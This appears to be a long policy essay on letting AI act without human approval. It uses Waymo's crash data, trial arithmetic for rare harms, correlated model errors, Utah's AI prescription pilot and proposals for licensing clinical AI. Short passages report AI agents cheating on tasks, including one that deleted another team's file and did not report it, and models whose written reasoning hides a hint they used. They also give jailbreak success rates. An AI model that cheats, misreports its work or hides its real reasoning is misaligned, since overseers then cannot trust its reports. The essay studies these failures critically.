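Driving has the largest record of AI acting alone where mistakes can kill. Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several American cities, and its software makes every steering and braking decision without anyone approving it first. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles this way. Waymo calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and about 80% fewer crashes causing any injury.

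*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) describes how Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. The human crash rate is the number of police-recorded crashes in the same cities, on the types of road Waymo uses, divided by the miles people drove on those roads. The calculation gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

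The benchmark needs a correction because people don't report every crash to the police, whereas federal rules make Waymo report even minor ones. For crashes with any injury, the researchers assume that police records miss 32%. If police recorded 68 crashes, the corrected benchmark would be 100, and an 80% reduction would mean Waymo had 20. Without the correction, 20 against 68 would still be a 71% reduction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. Waymo's count also includes crashes in which another driver hit its car.

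Waymo employees did this research, but insurance claims support its findings. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so better brakes and sensors in new cars don't explain the result.

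Waymo is clearly safer than the average driver on these roads, but that average includes drunk, exhausted, texting and teenage drivers. Its lead over a sober, experienced taxi driver must be smaller, and nobody has measured that lead as reliably. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles for a precise comparison of death rates, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death.

### Remote help, recalls and investigations

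When a Waymo car's software can't confidently resolve a situation, it can send a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps control of the car. Escalation like this can overwhelm the human reviewers when many cases become difficult at once. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed and some cars blocked the road. A hospital whose AI escalates a fifth of its cases could have the same problem during an epidemic, when physicians are busiest.

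Average crash rates can also hide a specific fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The district had reported further violations after an earlier fix. Because the cars share software, a fault affects the whole fleet rather than a single driver. A successful update can also correct every car much faster than human drivers could be retrained.

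Waymo's record also does not show that driverless cars in general are safe. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Its owner, General Motors, later stopped developing robotaxis. Evidence that one medical AI outperforms doctors will likewise apply only to that product.

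### Why driving has better data, and how far it carries over

Driving produces outcome data almost automatically. A crash happens within seconds of the mistake, it usually leaves visible damage, and the car's cameras record it. Researchers can then calculate crashes per mile driven. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, whereas people disagree about the right sentence for a burglar. Researchers also see how every trip ends, so they avoid the selective-labels problem that makes bail decisions hard to judge.

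Medicine could copy some of this. Utah could require Doctronic to report hospital admissions after its renewals, and compare them with admissions among similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. Similar patients would be hard to identify, though. Waymo's researchers can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but according to the state's own memo, nobody knows how people who choose an AI for their renewals differ from those who don't. They may be healthier and more comfortable with technology, or they may not have seen a doctor in years. Randomly offering the service to some patients first would solve this.

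The systems also differ in how they get their information. A car's sensors measure the road directly, and the retinal camera photographs the tissue the software judges. Doctronic's AI depends mostly on what a patient remembers and chooses to mention. A lawyer's client may not know which fact matters, and a witness may lie to a judge. The driving record is therefore most relevant to professional tasks where an instrument captures nearly everything the decision needs, such as reading a scan, and much less relevant to tasks where much of the work is getting the facts from people.

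Like the insulin trial, Waymo's record can't test Emanuel and colleagues' argument, because it has no third group of the same cars with a person behind the wheel who can take over. That person might prevent a few of the remaining crashes or cause new ones by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment.

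## What would make an AI's advantage decisive in practice

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers over more than a hundred million miles, whereas Utah may let a prescribing AI leave its strictest stage of oversight after 250 prescription renewals in a drug group. Most renewal mistakes do less damage than a car crash, but 250 renewals are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. An AI that is more accurate than professionals on average could still be a poor replacement for them, for example if most of its mistakes happen in the same week.

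### How many cases are enough

Suppose an AI renews 250 prescriptions and no patient comes to serious harm. An AI that seriously harmed 1 patient in 100 would still have an 8% chance of this result. If p is the true rate of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 250 cases the bound is 1.2%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without serious harm.

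*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule works only if someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. A physician who reads a renewal file may see that the AI skipped the kidney test, but won't see the patient go to hospital later.

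Some patients will also come to harm whatever the AI does. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a comparison group. People who take blood-pressure tablets end up in hospital for many reasons, so Utah would need a comparison group of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the ordinary way.

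Treating the upper bound as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, and use everything they already know. If a very similar system had already handled 1,000 renewals without serious harm, the bound after 250 more would be about 0.24% instead of 1.2%. But someone has to judge whether the earlier system was similar enough, which is hard if the developer has since changed the model.

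### Better, or not much worse

A trial that compares an AI with physicians has to allow for chance in both groups. The approximate number of patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of serious harm. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power.

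If 1.0% of patients come to serious harm with physicians and 0.5% with the AI, a trial needs about 4,700 patients per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs about 47,000. In both trials, about 47 patients would come to serious harm with physicians and half as many with the AI. The statistical evidence comes from the harms, so the rarer they are, the more patients a trial needs. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had about 4,700 patients per group, but it assigned clinicians rather than patients to the groups, so each patient provided somewhat less statistical information.

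These are superiority trials, which aim to show that one option is better. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new option is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of half a percentage point and the same power, the numbers look like this:

| What the trial tries to show | Serious harm with physicians | Serious harm with the AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
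| The AI is better | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| The AI is better | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| The AI is at most 0.5 points worse | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6,200 |
| The AI is at most 0.5 points worse | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1,200 |

A non-inferiority trial is therefore not always smaller than a superiority trial. It is much smaller if the AI really is better, but it then supports a weaker conclusion. Choosing the margin is as much a moral decision as a statistical one. A margin of half a percentage point would allow 50 extra serious harms among 10,000 patients, on top of the usual 100.

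The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Emanuel and colleagues predict that AI alone will be the best care, so they need to show superiority over physicians who use the AI. A hospital that wants to stop paying physicians to approve renewals could reasonably accept non-inferiority, because it would save money and shorten patients' waits. In either case, the comparison should be with physicians who have the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that two trials by Goh and colleagues made this comparison on written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnosis, against 76% for physicians using it, but the two were almost level on management, at 43.7% and 43.0%. No trial of diagnosis or treatment with real patients appears to have made the comparison yet.

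Regulators have mostly accepted much weaker evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 6 Medicine* (2026), the FDA authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, mostly through routes that don't require new clinical trials. Of the devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised trials. Such evidence may be adequate for software that measures a tumour for a radiologist to check, but it is a poor precedent for AI that decides alone.

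### Tests of "medical superintelligence"

Some developers have claimed much more than non-inferiority. King and Nori (2025) announced the results of Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator on the *New England Journal* puzzles under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. A peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), but the setting was still a simulation and the physicians were generalists. A superintelligent doctor should beat specialists who can use their normal references and consult each other.

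Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* summarises an argument by Deborah Raji and colleagues that the usual benchmarks can't measure clinical ability at all. They object that the questions are too simple and inflexible, and leave out what nurses and other staff know. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists newer benchmarks that address some of this. SCT-Bench has 750 questions about how a new and perhaps conflicting fact should change a diagnosis or plan, and a model that does well on multiple-choice exams may do badly on it. NOHARM uses experts' ratings of 4,249 possible actions, so it can penalise a model for leaving out something important as well as for recommending something dangerous.

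PhysicianBench is closest to physicians' actual work. Its 100 tasks come from real requests for specialist advice, and the AI must find information in a patient's record, reason about it, place orders and write notes. A task takes 27 software operations on average. An AI that performed each operation correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would finish only 76% of tasks of that length without a mistake. An AI can therefore score well on single questions and still often fail at whole tasks.

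But an AI could pass all of these tests without improving anyone's health. Ranji points out that quality measures often miss trust, communication and unintended harm, and he worries that research on AI will miss them too. A convincing test of superintelligence would need at least one trial that compares the AI with expert physicians who can also use it, and that measures strokes or deaths.

### Errors that arrive together

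An AI that misunderstands lisinopril endangers all its users, rather than just one physician's patients. In a heat wave, for example, thousands of people who take lisinopril may become dehydrated in the same week, which makes the drug riskier for their kidneys. If the AI never asks about dehydration, it will make the same mistake with every one of them who consults it.

Let N be the number of decisions, e the error rate, and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. The variance of the number of errors is

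N·e·(1 − e)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket is 1. Otherwise every pair of decisions adds a little to the variance, and 100,000 decisions form about five billion pairs.

If N = 100,000 and e = 1%, the expected number of errors is 1,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 31, and a year with more than 1,100 errors is very unlikely. If they are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01), the standard deviation is about 1,000. For example, nine years in ten might have about 670 errors and one year in ten about 4,000. The average is still 1,000, but the bad year might overwhelm hospitals that could easily have treated a steady number of patients each year.

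Correlation between errors also weakens the evidence that an AI is safe. With ρ = 0.01, 30,000 cases estimate an average error rate only about as precisely as 100 independent cases would. Adding more cases of the same kind hardly helps, because they would share the same good or bad year. A developer would learn more by testing in different seasons, hospitals and groups of patients. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so its bounds will be too optimistic for an AI whose errors cluster.

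Doctors make correlated errors because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, but a patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who may make different mistakes. A second AI offers less of this protection the more it resembles the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

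A later study of forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that a measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and that models fail together on hard questions even without a shared defect. This affects the 60% figure less, since it counts only shared wrong answers, but some wrong answers are plausible to everyone. Comparing the models with pairs of physicians on the same questions would be more informative.

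Using one AI to check another is riskier than it looks because both can make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A hospital that replaces its reviewing physicians with a second AI may therefore report very few errors just because the two systems agree.

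A shared system can still benefit people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off when all of them adopt it. It also cites work by Peng and Garg in which applicants facing a shared rule find suitable matches more easily, though results vary more for some. In medicine, as with Waymo's cars, one update could also fix a fault everywhere, provided somebody is counting the harms and quickly notices when they increase.

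### Knowing when to stop

An AI that passes its doubtful cases to a physician can be useful even if it is often unsure. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) lists this kind of escalation as one of four requirements, along with a defined scope, clinical evidence and clear liability. Its example of a case to escalate is a patient whose prescription has been stable for years but whose kidney function has recently declined.

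Current models differ widely in how often they decline a question instead of answering it wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's October results gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A model could get a low rate by declining nearly every question, but *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon also led the firm's overall knowledge score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones.

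If an AI handled prescriptions the way GPT-6.2 Astra handles these questions, about 59 of every 100 mistakes would go straight to the pharmacy and 41 would reach a physician. The comparison is rough, because recalling a fact is different from deciding on a renewal. This rate can also fall quickly. Artificial Analysis reported a drop from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised test, so it doesn't show that the newest model is worse. A developer can also add a fixed rule that works even when the model is confident, such as sending every patient without a kidney test in the past year to a physician.

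Cheating is a different failure from guessing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. A medical agent might similarly record "no recent illness" without asking the patient, because it can't renew the prescription until the form is complete.

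GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash followed treatment recommendations best of the seven models in Google's own study, and GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses. A good score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the others. The worry in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured cheating in clinical work.

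Users may also try to talk an AI into something it should refuse. Gray Swan records 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to get past models' safeguards, of which 2.8% succeeded. In its November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. People lie to doctors too, but a doctor who hears the same story repeatedly becomes suspicious, and a trick that works on one doctor usually doesn't work on all of them. Limits outside the model help, such as software that can't issue a controlled drug even if a user persuades the AI to prescribe one.

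### When the model changes

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A trial with 47,000 patients per group would take years, and by the time it finished, the model it tested would no longer be on sale. IT之家 reports that Emanuel tells sceptics that the forecast is about AI four years from now, and that AI will be much better by then. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but a hospital can only approve a version that already exists.

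Newer versions of an AI are usually better on average, but they can be worse at something that matters. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A medical AI could similarly stop mentioning a drug interaction while its average score went up.

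The developer doesn't need to repeat the whole trial after an update if most decisions stay the same. It can run the new version on 10,000 stored cases, and if 100 decisions differ, experts need to judge only those 100, because the errors in the rest haven't changed. This works less well for an AI that interviews patients, because the new version may ask questions that the stored cases don't answer. Stored cases also can't show how the AI would handle a drug that came on the market last month, so a cautious hospital would have physicians approve the first few thousand decisions after a major update and track how those patients do.

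### Patients who have no professional to see

For many people, the realistic alternative to an AI is a long wait for a professional or no help at all. AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* found that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days. Legal help is even harder to get. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

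Suppose 10,000 people need a renewal. Physicians get 1% wrong but can reach only 7,000 people in time. An AI gets 2% wrong and can reach everyone. These invented figures allow three arrangements:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | People who run out of tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 70 | 3,000 |
| AI for everyone | 200 | 0 |
| Physicians for 7,000, AI for the other 3,000 | 130 | 0 |

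Giving everyone the AI is better than using only physicians if running out of tablets is at least about 4% as harmful as a wrong decision. So an AI can be worth using even if it makes twice as many errors as physicians. But the third arrangement is better than either, so the access argument by itself supports AI only for people without a doctor.

Physicians' time also matters. If a physician spends five minutes on each renewal, the 7,000 renewals take 583 hours, enough for 1,750 appointments of 20 minutes. Using the AI for everyone would add 70 errors compared with the mixed arrangement, but those appointments might well prevent more harm than the errors would cause. But hospitals can also free up time without having AI make the decisions. Stanford HAI reports that physicians using AI to write their notes spent up to 83% less time on them.

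If renewals, scans or legal complaints become almost free, people will ask for more of them, and the total number of errors may rise even if the error rate falls. The savings will reach patients only if somebody passes them on.

### Losing the skill to take over

Removing professionals from routine decisions may leave them less able to help with the rest. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

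This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The fall is still worrying, because the doctors were experienced and the second period covered only a few months. A student who has always worked with AI may never learn the skill.

Emanuel and colleagues expect deskilling to strengthen the case for AI alone, but deskilling also makes the AI harder to do without. A system that escalates its hardest cases needs physicians who can handle them, and physicians learn to do that partly by working through thousands of easy cases. If the system fails for a week, someone has to do all its work. Health systems also need skilled people to tell whether the AI is wrong.

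Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. A hospital could reserve a random tenth of renewals for physicians, which would keep them in practice and provide a comparison group for measuring the AI. If the AI is better, this would cause some additional errors. Accepting those errors to keep a fallback seems reasonable when they are mild but is harder to justify when they kill people.

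### Reasons and appeal

A person who loses a case or is refused a treatment usually wants to know why, and an average accuracy figure doesn't explain the decision. *Monoculture Robust Learning* summarises work by Black and colleagues on how equally accurate models can reach conflicting decisions about the same person. If one model would detain a defendant and an equally accurate one would release him, the court can't justify detention by citing the model's accuracy.

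Reasons also help people correct errors. A defendant who learns that the AI counted a conviction belonging to someone with the same name can point this out, and the woman on lisinopril can mention that she has been vomiting. These are broken-leg facts, and the person affected is often the only one who knows them. But this works only if the stated reason was the real one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose more, and human judges don't always give their real reasons either. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, a sympathetic defendant swayed federal judges, who would have had trouble admitting this in an opinion.

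An appeal needs a decision-maker who might disagree for a good reason. Running the same model again will mostly reproduce the first answer, and a different company's model may make the same error. Human review is slow and often less accurate, but it can be limited to a small number of cases. If 2% of people appeal, professionals review 200 cases in 10,000, and errors are probably more common in those cases than in the rest. The people least able to complain won't be among them, though, so appeals can't replace reviewing a random sample of cases.

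### What the public accepts

Patients seem to want AI in medicine but don't want it in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch et al., 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, but 73% preferred physicians to lead decisions, even if those decisions were slightly less accurate. This challenges the assumption that patients will choose whatever is most accurate, though "slightly" doesn't specify how much accuracy they would give up.

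Their distrust extends to the institutions that would use the AI. In *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nong and Platt found that 66% of American adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Both surveys took place in 2023, before most people had used a good model. A more recent survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 84% of AI experts but only 44% of the public expected AI to improve medical care over the next 20 years. Mesko's poll, in which 36% of 348 people on LinkedIn said that regulators would never let AI prescribe alone, reflects the views of Mesko's followers more than those of the public.

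A good safety record doesn't quickly remove such doubts. In early 2025, when Waymo already had strong evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers, the motoring organisation AAA found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car. Yet many people in San Francisco were paying to ride in one. Surveys about an unfamiliar technology are probably a poor guide to whether people will use it once it is cheap, convenient and available, but they are more useful for predicting what people will want from legislators after the first widely reported death.

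### One renewal, condition by condition

The woman whose lisinopril runs out on Friday can't see a physician for five weeks. Suppose Utah let its renewal AI send the prescription to the pharmacy without a physician approving it first. The conditions for doing so look like this:

| Condition | What is known | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is narrow | The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance | Yes |
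| It is at least as accurate as ordinary care | Physicians mostly agreed with it, but nobody has measured their own error rate | Not shown |
| Serious harm is rare | 250 harmless renewals would still allow a rate of 1.2% | Not shown |
| It has the facts it needs | It asks about illness and tests but doesn't require medical records | Partly |
| It escalates the right cases | It escalates many, but nobody has counted the ones it should have escalated and didn't | Partly |
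| It resists manipulation | Testers found attacks, but the drugs most worth lying for are off the list | Partly |
| Somebody would notice a bad week | The targets for reducing oversight don't include hospital admissions | No |
| Updates can't undo the evidence | The company can tune the system after physicians have tested it | Not shown |
| She can reach a human | She or her pharmacist can ask for a physician | Yes |
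| It is better than her alternative | She would otherwise go five weeks without tablets | Probably |

The last row matters a lot in her case. If the AI asks whether she has been ill, and escalates her case when she has no recent kidney test, a 30-day renewal is very likely safer than no treatment. It also gives her time to get the test. Her neighbour, whose own physician can renew the same drug by Friday, has much less to gain and would be relying on the rows that nobody has filled in.

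Utah could fill in several of these gaps by offering the AI to a random half of the people who ask for a prescription renewal. If about 1% of patients on ordinary renewals come to serious harm, 12,400 people would be enough to test whether the AI raises that rate by at most half a percentage point. Adding a third group of 6,200, in which a physician approves each of the AI's decisions, would also test whether the physician's approval makes patients safer.

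## How medical licensing and device law treat AI

A future trial showing that Utah's AI renews prescriptions more safely without a physician's approval would not make that arrangement legal, because American law divides the regulation of medicine between the FDA and the states. The FDA decides which products companies may sell for diagnosis or treatment, and the states decide who may practise medicine.

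Both systems regulate the woman's lisinopril. The FDA approved the drug, and federal law lets a pharmacist dispense it only on a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Her state decides who qualifies for a license. This division worked well enough when every product was an object or a narrow piece of software and every practitioner was human.

The retinal screening software fits the FDA's system because it answers one question about one kind of photograph. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks like this (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). A general-purpose generative model fits less easily because it can interpret a blood test, choose a dose and advise a patient about diet, and no finite set of tests covers everything it might do. It can also be hard to say who made it. One company may have built the model, another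 adapted it for medicine and a third supplied a plug-in, as Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative model (Bressman, 2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*).

State licensing is also a poor fit for such a model, because a medical board expects an applicant to have a degree, years of supervised training and passing exam results, and to be able to appear at a hearing if something goes wrong.

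### Where the FDA draws its line

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Two law firms summarise the four conditions for this exemption, Cooley in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's chart or a guideline. It must make its recommendations to a health professional. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

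For a few kinds of software, the rules work out roughly like this:

| What the software does | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| Grades a photograph of the retina | No, because it analyses an image |
| Gives a physician several options for the lisinopril, with reasons | Probably |
| Tells the physician only to renew | The FDA won't enforce its rules if renewal is the only clinically appropriate option |
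| Tells the patient to keep taking the tablets | No, because the advice doesn't go to a professional |
| Sends the renewal to the pharmacy | No, because it acts instead of advising a professional |

The third row reflects a change made in January 2026. The FDA's 2022 guidance had not allowed software to give a single recommendation, and critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency was adding conditions that Congress had not written. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the new policy as a softer stance within the same approach. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". It has also only promised not to enforce its rules, so a later commissioner could reverse the policy without asking Congress.

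The condition about independent review assumes that a physician who can check the reasons for a recommendation will do so, and do it well, which is doubtful. The health workers in Kano followed the AI's helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate. But the exemption depends on the software's intended use, so a product can avoid FDA review because physicians are supposed to check its recommendations, even if few do.

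The FDA loosened other rules that month. The day after publishing the new guidance, it withdrew an older document on clinically evaluating medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. FDA commissioner Martin Makary planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's digital-health guidance and previewed a new risk-based framework for AI, according to The Compliance Signal. The health department, which oversees the FDA, also asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC urged the department to put patients' privacy first. The AMA has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

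None of the January changes lets a generative AI treat patients alone. The FDA's most important step in that direction has been not to intervene in Utah's pilot.

### Utah's legal argument

Utah could waive its own rules fairly easily because a 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to relax state requirements for companies that test AI under an agreement. Doctronic's waiver comes from such an agreement, so it is temporary and covers only that company's service.

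Utah cannot waive federal law, so the state and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of practising medicine, which the states control. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that an AI that prescribes by itself is a device under FDA guidance. He also cites a bill in Congress that would allow AI to prescribe, and infers that the law is at best unsettled until the bill passes. That inference is a little weak, since legislators also write bills to confirm what they think the law already allows.

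Both sides could be right, one about medical licensing and the other about device law. A cardiologist who programs a pacemaker is practising medicine with a regulated device. Software that makes the decision itself may do the work of both the practitioner and the device, and state permission would not remove the need for FDA permission.

The proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 roughly reflects this view. It would let an AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Under the bill, Doctronic would still need FDA approval or clearance. The bill had not left committee by April 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

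### Three ways to license an AI

Some researchers think AI needs a new kind of licence because of the gap between the two systems. Bressman and colleagues proposed one in November 2025. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed another in April 2026, in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. A few months later, Wachter and Emanuel argued in public about whether AI would do better without doctors. They disagreed about how good AI would become, but not about how a government should assess it.

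The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a new type of health-care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI. The three proposals compare as follows:

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
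|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence | The AI system | The AI system | The company that operates it |
| Who grants it | Ideally a new federal board | A new federal office | A state official with an advisory board |
| Entry test | Technical tests of each competency | At least the median human score on medical licensing exams | Benchmarks that the state sets |
| Supervised period | A "residency" at accredited health systems | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Normally two years on a provisional licence, with physician review if the state requires it |
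| Scope | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in a defined setting | Whatever the AI has validated competency for, within its licence class |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or revocation | Federal monitoring, with enforcement left largely to the states | Fines, restrictions, suspension or revocation |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year | Every one or two years | Annual performance reports |

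The entry tests differ most in how much they would reveal. Bergman and colleagues would require a score at or above the human median on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. Bressman thinks passing such an exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do well on it and still make up facts, flatter patients or give different answers to the same question. He is probably right, since current models would very likely pass, and almost all the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period.

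Bressman and colleagues would also let each hospital decide which of the licensed functions an AI may perform there, as hospitals already do with surgeons. A model licensed nationally to interpret images might lose that privilege at one hospital if it did badly on that hospital's patients. Bergman told Penn LDI that local testing should be "nonnegotiable". His example was a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic. Good results in Epic's own reports did not guarantee good results in a hospital's patients.

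An annual check is slow for products whose makers release new models every few months. The Cicero act would partly address this by making companies keep a copy of every version for two years, so that auditors could rerun an old decision. But it exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose LLMs as an example. If an AI were built on another company's LLM, the exemption would cover the component that made most of the decision.

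### One AI, two licences

Suppose a company wants its AI to provide primary care in a rural county whose last physician has retired.

Bergman and colleagues propose that the AI first take the exams and then work in a clinic while clinicians elsewhere review its cases. If it saw 2,000 patients and none came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below 0.15%. The AI would then get a one- or two-year licence for that kind of clinic. In the example Bergman gave Penn LDI, the AI could take histories and recommend next steps, but a clinician would still have to sign prescriptions. It could ask the woman on lisinopril about vomiting, but she would then have to wait for a clinician's signature.

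This is cautious, but it leaves part of the physician shortage unaddressed. Bergman himself argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't replace tens of thousands of missing physicians, and that only autonomous AI really adds capacity. An AI adds less capacity if it can't renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. The company would presumably use more data to ask for a wider scope later.

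Under the Cicero act, the company applies to its state on 1 January. The state has 30 days to say whether anything is missing from the application and then 90 days to decide, so its deadline is 1 May, or 31 May if an ethics board needs more time. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence. A company official must swear under penalty of perjury that the company meets the minimum requirements, including those on insurance and safety. The provisional licence lasts 90 days, to 30 July, unless the state decides sooner.

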